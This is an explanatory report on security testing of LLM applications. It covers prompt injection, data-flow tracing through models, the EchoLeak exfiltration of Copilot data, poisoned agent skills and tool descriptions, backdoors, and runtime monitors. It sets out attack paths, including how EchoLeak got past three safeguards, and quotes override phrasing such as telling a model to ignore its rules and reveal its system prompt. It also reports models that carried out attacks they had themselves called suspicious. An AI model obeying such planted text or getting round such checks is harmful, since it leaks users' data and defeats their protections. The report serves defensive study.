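# Detecting vulnerabilities specific to large language models: what conventional security scanners miss and which techniques can find it

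## How security scanners work and why language models escape them

A security scanner automatically examines or tests a software system for weaknesses. Companies have long used scanners to find programming mistakes in their code and websites before attackers do. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have weaknesses that don't require a mistake in the code, so tools that look for such mistakes mostly miss them. In prompt injection, an outsider hides an instruction in, for example, an email, and an AI assistant that processes the email may follow the instruction. A model can also reproduce private text from its training data. Someone who tampers with a model before others download it can plant behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen phrase appears. In August 2026, prompt injection ranked first in the risk list of OWASP, a non-profit that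 publishes security guidance, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* noted that few incidents have been recorded.

### The parts of a language-model application

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. Training on an enormous body of text sets the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine these probabilities. No programmer writes the weights, and nobody can read a rule from them as they can from a line of source code.

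*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) defines an LLM application as a software system that uses a large language model to process and generate loosely structured data, such as ordinary language. The developer usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the application places before the user's input. The system prompt, the conversation so far and any documents must all fit into the context window, which holds everything the model can take into account at one time. With retrieval, the application searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the context window. Tools are functions that the model can call by writing a request in the right format, for example to search the web, send a message or run a command. An agent is a model run in a loop, in which its output triggers an action, the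 result goes back into the context window, and the model continues until the task ends. After a few rounds, much of the text in the context window may come from neither the developer nor the user.

### How conventional tools find flaws

Static analysis examines source code without running it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes two tools that do this. Bandit turns a Python program into a syntax tree, a map of its grammatical structure, and runs a set of security checks over the tree. CodeQL analyzes code more deeply, storing it in a database and following data from function to function. This technique, called data-flow analysis, traces untrusted input from each place it enters the program through assignments and calls. It raises an alert if the input reaches an operation where it could do harm without first passing through a step that makes it safe.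 Both tools need someone to define in advance what insecure code looks like. A missing permission check or a flaw in the business rules often has no pattern to define, and the same paper lists both among the flaws that pattern rules cannot detect.

Dynamic testing examines a running application from the outside. The scanner sends crafted inputs and observes the responses (Sun, Yao and colleagues, *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, 2026). A database error on the page, or a list with more records than it should have, points to a flaw. If the program has a specification, the test can be stricter because the specification defines the correct result. For example, a withdrawal of 50 must lower the balance by 50. Dynamic testing needs no source code, but it covers only the parts of the application that the scanner can reach and crawl (*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, 2026).

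Fuzzing is cruder but has been very productive. A fuzzer generates large numbers of malformed inputs and checks whether any of them make the program fail. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), a security analysis of an AI agent, credits fuzzing mainly with finding memory corruption and protocol bugs. The technique depends on a clear sign of failure, such as a crash, which the tool can detect automatically. It can therefore try millions of inputs without human supervision. Dependency scanning, also called software composition analysis, compares a project's third-party packages with databases of reported vulnerabilities and does no testing of its own.

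These tools make many mistakes even on the conventional code they were built to check. In *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza (2026) ran 15 scanners on 26 deliberately vulnerable Python applications containing 676 real flaws and 120 traps, which are pieces of safe code that look dangerous. On a 100-point scale that rewards finding flaws much more than avoiding false alarms, the best rule-based scanner, Semgrep, scored 17.7, and the best general-purpose language model scored 51.7. The top score, 73.0, went to a product sold by Pellew and Raza's own company. They also cite evaluations by NIST, the US standards agency, in which only 8 to 30% of tool warnings concerned security. Language models clearly help with scanning code, but a scanner that uses one is still examining code, and this report is about testing the model itself.

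### The same input in a query and in a prompt

SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and SQL injection is probably the best-understood flaw in application security. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry for it in a public catalogue of weakness types, gives the example of a program that lets a signed-in user search their own items by name. The program builds its query by gluing strings together:

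`SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '[user]' AND itemname = '[input]'`

A user who types a quotation mark where the developer expects an item name can close the quoted value early, and the database then parses whatever follows as SQL. In MITRE's example, the extra text adds a condition that is always true, so the query returns every item in the table, whoever owns it.

A static analyser handles this well. It marks the text box as untrusted, marks the query as a dangerous place for untrusted text to arrive, finds a plain string join between the two, and reports the line. GCVE's *CWE 89*, a copy of the entry in an open vulnerability database, notes that automated static analysis can often detect the weakness, and names data-flow analysis among the techniques. The repair is just as mechanical. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends a parameterised query, in which the program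 sends the command with a placeholder in it and supplies the value separately:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

The developer has now defined all the SQL before any user input arrives. The database treats a hostile string as a customer name to search for, and finds no match. A good scanner can recognise this repair. One of the traps in *RealVuln* is a login function that passes user input to a database library that parameterises it automatically, and Pellew and Raza mark down any scanner that flags it. The flaw, the fix and the scanner's check all depend on the boundary between SQL and user input, which the database enforces every time a query is parameterised.

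Now put the same kind of input into a prompt. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the catalogue's entry for prompt injection, imagines a small application that explains how two catalogue entries differ. Its template is a single sentence:

`Explain the difference between {first} and {second}`

A user supplies a proper identifier, then tells the model to forget its task and write verse in the voice of a pirate. The model gives a short explanation and then writes the pirate verse.

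A data-flow analyser could also trace this path, from the form field through the template to the call that invokes the model, but it has no safe version to compare the path with. Nearly every LLM application contains this path, because putting the user's words into a prompt is what the application is for. No placeholder exists to make it harmless, because the developer's sentence and the user's sentence reach the model as one sequence of tokens. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that inside the model there is only ever the "next token".

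Developers try to keep instructions and data apart in chat systems by labelling system and user messages, wrapping documents in tags, and training models to give the system prompt priority. These measures help, but the labels also reach the model as tokens, and training only makes the model likelier to respect them. A parameterised query, by contrast, keeps instructions and data separate whatever the user types. David C regards such measures as an attempt to impose a distinction on a technology that has none, and doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed. NIST (2025) calls the mixing of data and instructions a flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. The two views are compatible, since prompt injection and SQL injection have much the same cause, but the remedy that works for SQL has no counterpart in a prompt.

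MITRE's catalogue reflects this difference in its detection methods for prompt injection. It lists design review and dynamic analysis, with a person or program interpreting the results, but not static analysis.

### Four assumptions that no longer hold

**Code is separate from data.** Losing this boundary removes the fix and also changes what a scanner can trace. In an ordinary program, the source code determines which operations can follow which, so an analyser can list the possible paths. An agent chooses its next operation based on the text it is given. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* notes that agents make decisions by reasoning in natural language rather than through explicit control flow. The code may therefore contain no explicit path from an incoming email to an outgoing payment, because that path is created only when the model writes the call.

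Conventional scanning relies on the same input producing the same behaviour. Sun and colleagues confirm each web scanner finding by resending the same request from a clean starting state and examining the response. This is usually enough for a web application, but often not for a language model, because most applications pick each token partly at random. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) names retraining as another reason the same input can produce different outputs on different days. MITRE therefore advises testers to run the same case several times, and to test again whenever the model or its weights change.

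A small test can easily miss an attack that works only some of the time. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of missing it in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When an attack works one time in twenty, a single try misses it 95% of the time and twenty tries miss it 36% of the time. It takes 59 tries to bring the chance of a miss below 5%. A tester could switch off random sampling, but if the deployed system samples, the test would use a different configuration from the one users have.

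**Inputs have a bounded format.** The application in MITRE's pirate example can be fixed by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits, which leaves no room for a second sentence. An email assistant can't restrict incoming email this way. MITRE rates input sanitising as highly effective against prompt injection, which is fair for a catalogue number but hard to believe for free text, where, as David C observes, an attacker can endlessly rephrase a request that a filter of known phrases would block. Databases also have to accept free text, including surnames like O'Reilly whose apostrophe can break a query, but parameterisation makes the content of that text irrelevant, whereas a language model's response depends on it.

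The same loss also hurts fuzzing. A modern fuzzer can measure which branches of a program its inputs have exercised and generate new inputs to reach the rest. A language model runs essentially the same code for every prompt, so code coverage gives almost no indication of how much of the model's behaviour has been tested.

Conventional scanners rely on failures being easy to recognise. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* defines testing as the search for inputs *x* where O(F(*x*)) = 1. Here F is the application and O is an oracle, a function that returns 1 if the output is a failure and 0 otherwise. For a fuzzer, O checks whether the program crashed. The paper's examples of LLM failures are harder to check automatically. They include a recommended route that no car can drive and a search that leaves out the minimum rating the user asked for. Such answers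 can be fluent and well-formed, so marking them wrong requires information about the roads or the request. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classes language models as "oracle-deficient systems" for this reason. It recommends checking whether behaviour stays reasonable across related inputs. For example, rewording a question should not reverse the answer.

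Some failures are still easy to detect. If a tester puts a random string in the system prompt, a simple search will find that string in a reply, though it will miss a leak that changes the string's form. A tester can also check the logs for messages an agent sent to addresses the user never mentioned, since the agent's visible reply may look innocent. Detecting other failures requires an evaluator, the component that decides whether an attack succeeded. The evaluator is often another language model, which makes its own errors.

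### What conventional tools still catch

Most of an LLM application is ordinary software, and conventional security tools are still useful for checking it. In August 2026, Amazon disclosed a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, a library for building agents. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, the library's shell tool required human consent, but a crafted prompt could set a parameter that bypassed this check, after which the agent might run operating-system commands chosen by the attacker. Version 0.8.0 fixed the check but did not make any model more resistant to manipulation. A dependency scanner that has a record of the flaw can find every project still using the old version.

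Data-flow analysis is also useful for checking how a program handles model output. MITRE lists a real case in which a library used a model to generate SQL and display the results, and an injected prompt could run arbitrary Python code. The dangerous step is the ordinary one of passing untrusted text to a code interpreter, and an analyser can catch it if configured to treat the model's output as untrusted. Scanners that search source code for passwords can also find one left in a prompt template.

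NIST says that conventional scanning of model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but that finding a vulnerability trained into the model needs new approaches. A scanner can look for malicious code that runs when a program loads the file, because that code has a recognisable form, whereas planted behaviour is a slight difference in a very large collection of numbers. A list of software packages also misses part of the supply chain, which, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026), includes other companies' models, their training data, and adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model).

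### Weaknesses as breaches of a policy

Conventional security scanners can apply the same rules to every customer's software because some behaviors, such as letting strangers overwrite a program's memory, are vulnerabilities in any program. Whether a language model's output is a failure can depend on the application. A pirate poem is a failure in a banking assistant but a success in a children's story app, and the output alone doesn't show which it is. A vulnerability in a language model is therefore a breach of a stated policy by a stated attacker, and a test must specify both the policy and the attacker.

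NIST describes attackers by what they control, which may be queries to the model, resources it takes in such as web pages and documents, some of its training data, or its weights. Suppose a company is testing an email assistant. It assumes that an attacker can email the user but cannot log in to the user's account, and its policy is that no message leaves the account unless the user asked for it. The tester therefore puts the attack in an incoming email and checks whether the assistant sends a message the user didn't request. Typing the same instruction into the user's own chat box would not reveal a violation, because the user is allowed to send mail.

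The main weaknesses differ in just these respects:

| Weakness | What happens | What the attacker controls | Policy at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user | The user's message; in *indirect* prompt injection, content the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output | Who may give the model instructions |
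| Jailbreak | A user's prompt gets the model to break its own safety rules | The user's message | What the model may produce for any user |
| Training-data extraction | The model reproduces memorised training text in its output | Usually the user's message | Which training text must stay private |
| Hidden-context exposure | The model reveals text that the application supplied to it but did not mean for the user, such as the system prompt or retrieved documents | The user's message, or content the model reads | What in the context window is confidential |
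| Backdoor | Behaviour that someone planted in the weights appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present | Training data or weights, before the model reaches its users | What the model should do on every input |

Extraction depends on memorisation, which occurs when a model's weights encode specific training text, so that the model gives that text unusually high probability.

Definitions of jailbreaking and prompt injection vary. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. NIST groups jailbreaks and direct prompt injection under "direct prompting attacks", while MITRE warns that jailbreaks and indirect injections may have root causes other than a badly constructed prompt. The narrower definitions work better for testing, because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak test but the victim in an indirect-injection test. A model could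 refuse every harmful request from its user and still obey instructions in a stranger's web page, and a combined score would hide that.

Most borderline cases can be settled by asking who is attacking and where the behaviour comes from. For example, hidden text on a web page might make an assistant produce forbidden material for a user who only wanted a summary. This is indirect prompt injection because the user is not the attacker, even if the hidden text is copied from a jailbreak. NIST lists jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection.

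Other cases fall under two headings. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 29 recorded vulnerabilities under MITRE's prompt-injection entry, including one from November 2026 in a product named OpsTree REMS. Logged-in users could tell its chat assistant to ignore its rules and reveal the hidden system prompt, so the injection led to hidden-context exposure. Recording both is useful because they have different remedies. If the developer follows OWASP's advice, as SC Media reports it, and keeps passwords and tokens out of hidden context, the exposure does much less harm, but the injection still works.

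A private phone number in a reply could have come from the model's weights or from a document that the application retrieved, and the reply looks the same either way. A tester can remove the document and repeat the question several times. If the number keeps appearing, the document was not its only source, and training-data extraction becomes the more likely explanation, although a model can also produce a plausible number by chance.

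Backdoors and jailbreaks can also look alike. NIST describes poisoned training data that makes a chosen word or phrase act as a universal jailbreak, and strings found by automated search that have much the same effect on models nobody has tampered with. The difference is whether the model was poisoned during training, so a planted trigger should lose its effect on a clean copy of the model, if one exists for comparison.

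The table does not include some deceptions, such as a candidate inventing a degree on a CV. In that case, the recruiter's model follows its proper instructions but reaches a wrong conclusion because the data is false, which is a real problem but does not involve injection.

### An injection present and an attack that worked

David C uses a recruiting system as an example. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model approves it. The approval doesn't prove that the injection worked, because the candidate may have deserved an interview anyway. To find out, the tester has to run the CV more than once both with and without the hidden line, and check whether the model approves it less often without the line.

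A detector that screens incoming documents checks whether the text contains an injection. Attack success rate measures how the system responds to injections, as the share of attack attempts that the evaluator counts as successful. Confusing the two leads to misreading both results. If a detector flags 100 emails that contain injections and the model would have ignored 95 of them, those 95 flags are not false alarms. A model that ignores those 95 has shown some resistance, but it hasn't detected anything.

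Failed attacks are still worth logging. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack. An attack can also partly succeed. If an agent tries to forward a confidential file but lacks permission, it has followed the attacker's instructions even though the file was not sent. Whether that counts as a success depends on the policy, and testers should decide this before they start counting.

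### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose a detector screens 10,000 emails, of which 100 contain an injection. (The numbers are invented for the arithmetic.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an injection | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags (90 out of 100, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags (198 out of 9,900, or 2%). Precision is the share of alerts that are real, and it is only 31% (90 out of 288) despite the high recall and low false-positive rate. If injections were ten times rarer and both rates stayed the same, only about 9 of 209 alerts would be real. Injections in ordinary mail may well be rarer than that, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones.

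Recall alone means very little, since a detector that flags everything scores 100%. Sun and colleagues report that language models working alone come close to this when detecting web vulnerabilities, with recall between 95.4% and 100% and false-positive rates between 49.6% and 85.0%. Scores that combine recall and precision also need care, because the weighting can change the ranking. Pellew and Raza rank scanners by a score that weights recall nine times as heavily as precision, and their own product comes first. With equal weights, a general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, beats it by 60.9 to 52.4. They publish both rankings and defend the first by arguing that a missed flaw does more harm than a false alarm.

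Most detectors produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a score becomes an alert. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless emails score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in ten of the twelve attack-email pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

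Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in usefulness. One might score 90% of attacks above every harmless email and the other 10% below every harmless email. Its AUROC is 0.90, and it can catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms. Another might score every attack above 90% of harmless emails and below the remaining 10%. Its AUROC is also 0.90, but it cannot catch any attacks without flagging at least 10% of harmless emails.

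## Tracing untrusted text through prompts, code and agent skills

Data-flow analysis can still find where an attacker's text could do damage in an LLM application. It lists paths from a *source*, where untrusted text comes in, to a *sink*, an operation that could cause harm. In SQL injection, these are the input field and the database query. An LLM application adds web pages, incoming emails, retrieved documents and tool results to the sources, since outsiders may have written any of them. Its sinks include tool calls, outgoing messages and any code that the model writes and the program runs. Links and images in a reply are also sinks, because displaying an image can make the user's software contact another site. The model sits between the sources and the sinks, and it has no source code to trace.

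### Tracing a path through the model

When an analyser reaches a function whose code it doesn't have, it relies on a summary of which inputs affect the result. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that no such summary exists for a call to a language model. CodeQL and Semgrep treat the model's reply as unconnected to the prompt, so they miss every path that runs through the model.

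The cautious alternative is to treat the model's reply as untrusted whenever any part of the prompt is untrusted. To test this rule, Xu and colleagues took 62 Python files that call a model and contain a dangerous operation. They paired the values that each program inserts into its prompts with the dangerous operations, which gave 353 pairs. Three reviewers then judged whether an attacker who controlled the value could get text through to the operation, and the majority said yes for 110 pairs. The cautious rule flags all 353 pairs, so it includes those 110 but also produces 243 false alarms, a precision of only 31.2%.

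PRISM, the tool that Xu and colleagues built, first asks what the model did with each inserted value. Three language models sort the behaviour into 25 categories, such as copying the value, summarising it or reducing it to a yes or no. A value counts as blocked if the model ignored it, refused the request, or lacked the information or abilities to use it. For an output *o* and inserted values *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the rule is then:

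`o is untrusted if, for some i, pᵢ is untrusted and pᵢ reaches o`

Another language model traces the reply through the rest of the code. When GPT-5.5 did the tracing, PRISM reached 93.6% recall and 72.5% precision. An attacker's text could reach the dangerous operation in 52 of 61 pairs when the reply was code, but in none of 11 when it was a general summary.

But it is risky to discard a value because the model ignored it. The "ignored" label describes what the model did with one ordinary value, and an attacker would choose a different one. The reviewers thought an attacker could get text through in four of the 30 pairs with this label.

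*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same decision by examining the model's internals. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to move information from one token's position to another. The paper proves that a small change to an inserted value can affect a transformer's output only through attention from later positions to that value. However, a value that receives very little attention can still determine the answer, so low attention doesn't prove that a value is harmless. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which attention patterns matter, and sets its threshold to miss about 1% of true flows.

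On programs that Sightline had not seen, 12–14% of the inserted values never reached the output, and Sightline correctly discarded 43.9–65.6% of these. The 1% miss rate holds only if new calls resemble the calls used to set the threshold, and attackers have a strong incentive to make them different. However, no attack got through in the paper's agent test.

### From an email to an outgoing request

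Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using material from their mailboxes, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw (CVE-2025-32711) that let an outsider steal this material by sending one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

The source is the email, which contains the attacker's instructions. It has no effect until the employee asks Copilot a question and the retrieval system selects the email as relevant. The email then enters the context window alongside internal documents. The model follows the instructions, picks out confidential details and writes them into a web address in its reply. The sink is the display of that reply. The employee's software requests the address automatically, without a click, which sends the details to the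 attacker's server.

This path contains two forbidden flows: an outsider's text determines where the application sends a request, and that request carries internal data out of the organisation. An analyser could find the path only if its list of sources included the mailbox, even though the mailbox belongs to the user. Its list of sinks would also have to include the display of a reply, which looks nothing like running a command.

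Microsoft had a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for outgoing links and a list of sites from which the browser could load content. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the attack got past all three. These safeguards examined the email's wording, the link's form and the request's destination, but none tracked where the data in the address had come from. The paper's proposed repairs include access control based on origin.

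Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and reported no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The paper also describes a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The stolen data left from the service's own servers, so monitoring on the victim's computer could have missed it.

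Willison (2025) regards the Copilot flaw as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Those products all combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. A developer can check an application for that combination before tracing any text through it. Schneider, in *Building a Security Scanner for LLM Apps*, adds that an agent that reads untrusted text and can delete records or spend money is vulnerable even if it has no private data to leak.

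### What code scanners now look for

Conventional scanners have begun to cover part of this problem. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) announced a rule for JavaScript and TypeScript that flags user input that flows into a system prompt. GitHub classifies the rule under MITRE's entry for prompt injection.

The rule's documentation, GitHub's *System prompt injection*, also covers tool descriptions, the text given to a model to explain what each tool does. It recommends either moving the input into a message labelled as the user's or accepting only values from a fixed list, such as three permitted personas. The label does not guarantee protection against injection, and an email assistant cannot restrict its input to a fixed list.

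Schneider explains why a scanner for LLM applications has to trace text further than one for SQL injection. The SQL scanner can flag every query built from unescaped text without tracing where the text came from, because escaping is good practice anyway. But a scanner that flagged every use of a model's output would overwhelm developers with alerts. Schneider's company, Promptfoo, sells a scanner whose language-model agents trace what goes into a prompt, how the program uses the reply, and which tools and permissions the model has.

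Schneider ran the scanner on code changes that had introduced known flaws, and describes a few cases but gives no detection rate. The scanner flagged a component of LangChain.js that sent model-written queries straight to a database. It detected a similar design in LlamaIndex, another library, but suppressed the alert because many teams rely on the database's own permissions. When Schneider changed only the policy, so that the scanner no longer assumed such permissions, it raised the alert on the same code.

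*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced model output to dangerous operations in 75 open-source repositories. Developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities found this way and fixed five.

### Skills and tool descriptions

Some dangerous paths in an agent never appear in code. A *skill* is a package that gives an agent a procedure for a particular task. Its main file contains instructions in ordinary language, and the package may also include scripts and reference documents. The agent loads the instructions when they are relevant to a task and follows them with whatever permissions the user has granted.

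Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, distinguish malicious skills, whose authors mean harm, from vulnerable ones, whose authors made a mistake. A well-meant skill might include an instruction to run the commands an agent finds on a web page, which lets whoever writes the page control the agent. An analyser that checked only the skill's scripts would miss this, because the dangerous instruction is written in English rather than code.

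Tool descriptions have the same weakness. Agents often get them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Gandhi and colleagues cite a demonstration in which instructions hidden in one tool's description changed how an agent used a trusted tool from another server. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites early research that found poisoned tools on 5.5% of MCP servers.

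*SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) tested how well scanners find harmful instructions in skills. In this system, one language model inserts a harmful change into a clean skill and records what it changed. A second model, the scanner, sees only the altered skill. It reports each problem with a quotation and proposes a repair. The system discards any finding whose quotation does not appear in the skill, and a verifier then compares the remaining findings with the recorded change.

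The record allows a stricter measure than most benchmarks use. A scanner might flag an altered skill for an unrelated reason, such as a missing permissions field, and still get credit for a detection. Mecca and colleagues therefore count separately how often a scanner reports anything and how often it finds the inserted change. They used 180 cases of their own, made by adding nine kinds of threat to each of 20 skills, and 165 cases from SKILL-INJECT, an independent benchmark. Each cell below gives the result on their own cases, then on SKILL-INJECT. A range means some findings were only a plausible match for the inserted change.

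| Scanner | Language model | Reported anything (%) | Found the inserted change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill Scanner (Cisco) | None | 7.2 / 0.6 | 2.2 / 0.6 |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | None | 40.6 / 80.0 | 25.0–26.1 / 29.7–31.5 |
| Skill Scanner | Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.6 / 100 | 93.9 / 78.8–79.4 |
| SkillSpector | Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.4 / 98.8 | 99.4 / 98.8 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 / 95.8 | 53.9–93.9 / 47.3–85.5 |
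| SkillSecurer | Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Without a language model, Cisco's scanner found almost nothing, and its one detection on SKILL-INJECT came from matching a stock phrase. Fixed rules can do better than that, as NVIDIA's scanner showed. It flagged 80% of the SKILL-INJECT cases, but found the inserted change in fewer than a third. Both products improved greatly once a model could read the skill and assess the purpose of its instructions. Most of the gain seems to come from the model, and much less from SkillSecurer's particular design.

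SkillSecurer's perfect scores may also overstate how well it detects inserted changes. Mecca and colleagues chose the 20 base skills from those their own scanner had already cleared, and chose Sonnet 5 because it did best on SKILL-INJECT. With DeepSeek V4 Pro instead, SkillSecurer found 91.7% and 97.0% of the inserted changes.

SkillSecurer's false-positive rate is hard to measure because skills labelled normal can still contain weaknesses. It flagged 45 of 130 skills that another benchmark had labelled normal, with 87 separate findings. A majority of three human reviewers agreed with 74 of the 87 findings, so most of them point to real weaknesses.

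A scanner that uses a language model is itself open to prompt injection, because the model reads the text being checked. Gandhi and colleagues tell their reviewing model to distrust the skill, but that instruction is no more binding than any other line in a prompt. Their other precautions limit the damage. The reviewing model has no tools, must quote the skill exactly, and can add to the fixed rules' findings but not remove them, although a later validation step can reject findings from either source. An attacker who manipulated the reviewing model could still hide whatever the fixed rules miss, which could be most of the problem, judging by the table. The changes in both of SkillSecurer's benchmarks target the agent that will use the skill, so its 100% does not measure resistance to text aimed at the scanner.

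A model can also refuse to scan a skill. Mecca and colleagues tried Claude Fable 5, but its security safeguards stopped every run. When this happens, the scanner should report the skill as unchecked, because an empty list of findings would look like a clean result.

### Published skills, alone and in combination

Estimates of how many published skills are vulnerable vary widely. Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, analysed 31,132 of them and flagged 26.1% as vulnerable. Their scanner had 86.7% precision and 82.5% recall on hand-labelled skills, so its false alarms and misses roughly cancel out. Their definition of "vulnerable" affects the estimate much more, because it includes malicious code, careless code and anything that could enable harm, such as a dependency with no fixed version. Only 5.2% of the skills had patterns that they consider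 strong signs of malice.

Mecca and colleagues flagged 17.6% of 954 popular skills, and reviewers confirmed 84 of the 100 findings they checked. Gandhi and colleagues scanned 1,587 skills from highly rated GitHub repositories and reported 59 findings, of which analysts confirmed 53. Mecca and colleagues also cite a study that confirmed 157 of 98,380 skills as malicious, or about 0.16%. The studies sampled different collections, and a figure for "vulnerable skills" means little without a definition of what was counted.

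Checking skills one at a time also misses flaws that arise only when skills are combined. In an example from Gandhi and colleagues, a backup skill copies login keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill by another author uploads recent files from that folder to a public service. Each skill works as intended, but a hostile web page could induce the agent to run one after the other, publishing the keys.

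Their scanner looks for such flaws by building a graph of the installed skills. It links a skill that writes a file or setting to any skill that reads it, then searches for paths that carry untrusted text or sensitive data to a risky operation. On SCR-Bench, a benchmark of 1,325 skill sets, it had 98.7% precision and 99.6% recall. Fixed rules alone found 146 of 267 risky sets with no false alarms. Adding a language model, which could spot connections that existed only in the instructions, caught nearly all the rest. Among the 1,587 GitHub skills, the scanner found two dangerous combinations, and test attacks worked on both. One linked a skill that retrieves conversation history to a skill that sends Slack messages.

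### Tracking where data came from at run time

A static analyser has to consider every path an agent might take, while a runtime monitor only has to follow the one the agent takes. *SPA* (2026) explains how two such monitors, FIDES and CaMeL, track data.

FIDES gives the agent's context two labels, one for how confidential its contents are and one for how trustworthy. Whenever the agent reads something new, FIDES combines the new item's labels with the existing ones. Before each tool call, it compares the labels with a policy. For example, when an email assistant reads a message from a stranger, its context becomes untrusted. If the policy allows only trusted text to influence outgoing mail, FIDES then blocks any attempt to send a message. The check, which *APPA* (2026) describes as deterministic, doesn't depend on recognising the injection, so the injection's wording makes no difference.

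CaMeL keeps a finer record by using an interpreter to track which values depend on which others, and it separates planning from the processing of untrusted data (*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, 2026). Each value has a label that lists the sources that influenced it and who may read it (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026). With labels like these, a web address built from a confidential file would inherit the file's restrictions. A policy check could then stop the kind of request that leaked data from Copilot, whatever form the address took.

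These systems detect forbidden flows, which may or may not be attacks. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) observes that harm can come from the influence of untrusted data as well as from its content, so a monitor has to check where a value came from. But the monitor also blocks a harmless reply to a stranger's email if its policy forbids untrusted data from influencing the reply. An evaluator counting attacks would call this a false alarm, even though the monitor applied its policy correctly.

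Such blocks can make an agent much less useful. Once a FIDES context contains untrusted text, every later action that depends on that context is also labeled untrusted, even if the text had no effect on it. Users also sometimes want outside text to influence the agent, as in the example in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) of an agent that needs to follow external documentation.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with its own system, ELBA, on the Slack tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies enforced, but its lead fell to about 15% with policies off, which suggests that CaMeL's policy checks cause much of the gap. Both systems resisted all 105 attacks even with policies off, so the test could not show how much the checks add to security.

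Several remedies aim to recover the lost usefulness. An agent can ask a person to approve a blocked action, though Liu and colleagues warn that people tire of approval requests. FIDES can also hide untrusted content from the planning model, so that reading an email does not taint the whole context. Sightline tracks only the inputs that influenced an output, which removed about half of the unnecessary labels in an agent test.

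### Exposure and obedience

A path from a source to a sink shows that an attacker's text could reach a dangerous operation, but not that the model would obey the text or that the rest of the program would allow the action. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, found 23,866 potentially dangerous operations in 67 agent repositories, and evidence of a path from an input to 9,821 of them. In a separate pilot, Cui reproduced 22 security-sensitive behaviours. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and guards in the code made the other 20 safe under the conditions tested. The pilot is too small to give a general rate, but it shows that many alarming paths can be harmless.

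Models also resist many attacks that the software around them permits. While testing PRISM, Xu and colleagues used two models to try to reproduce every closed prompt-injection vulnerability in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They could reproduce six, and the models' safety training stopped the others.

Mecca and colleagues attacked five vulnerable skills, running the agent with each of six models, and 13 of the 30 attacks succeeded. None succeeded with Claude Sonnet 5, while four of the five succeeded with Kimi K3 and four with DeepSeek V4 Flash. For two of the skills, the output of all six models described the attack as suspicious, but some models carried it out anyway.

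Repairing the instructions helped, but the attack still succeeded in three of the 30 runs. In one, the model ignored a new step that required the user's consent. In the other two, the agent never reached the part of the file containing the new prohibition.

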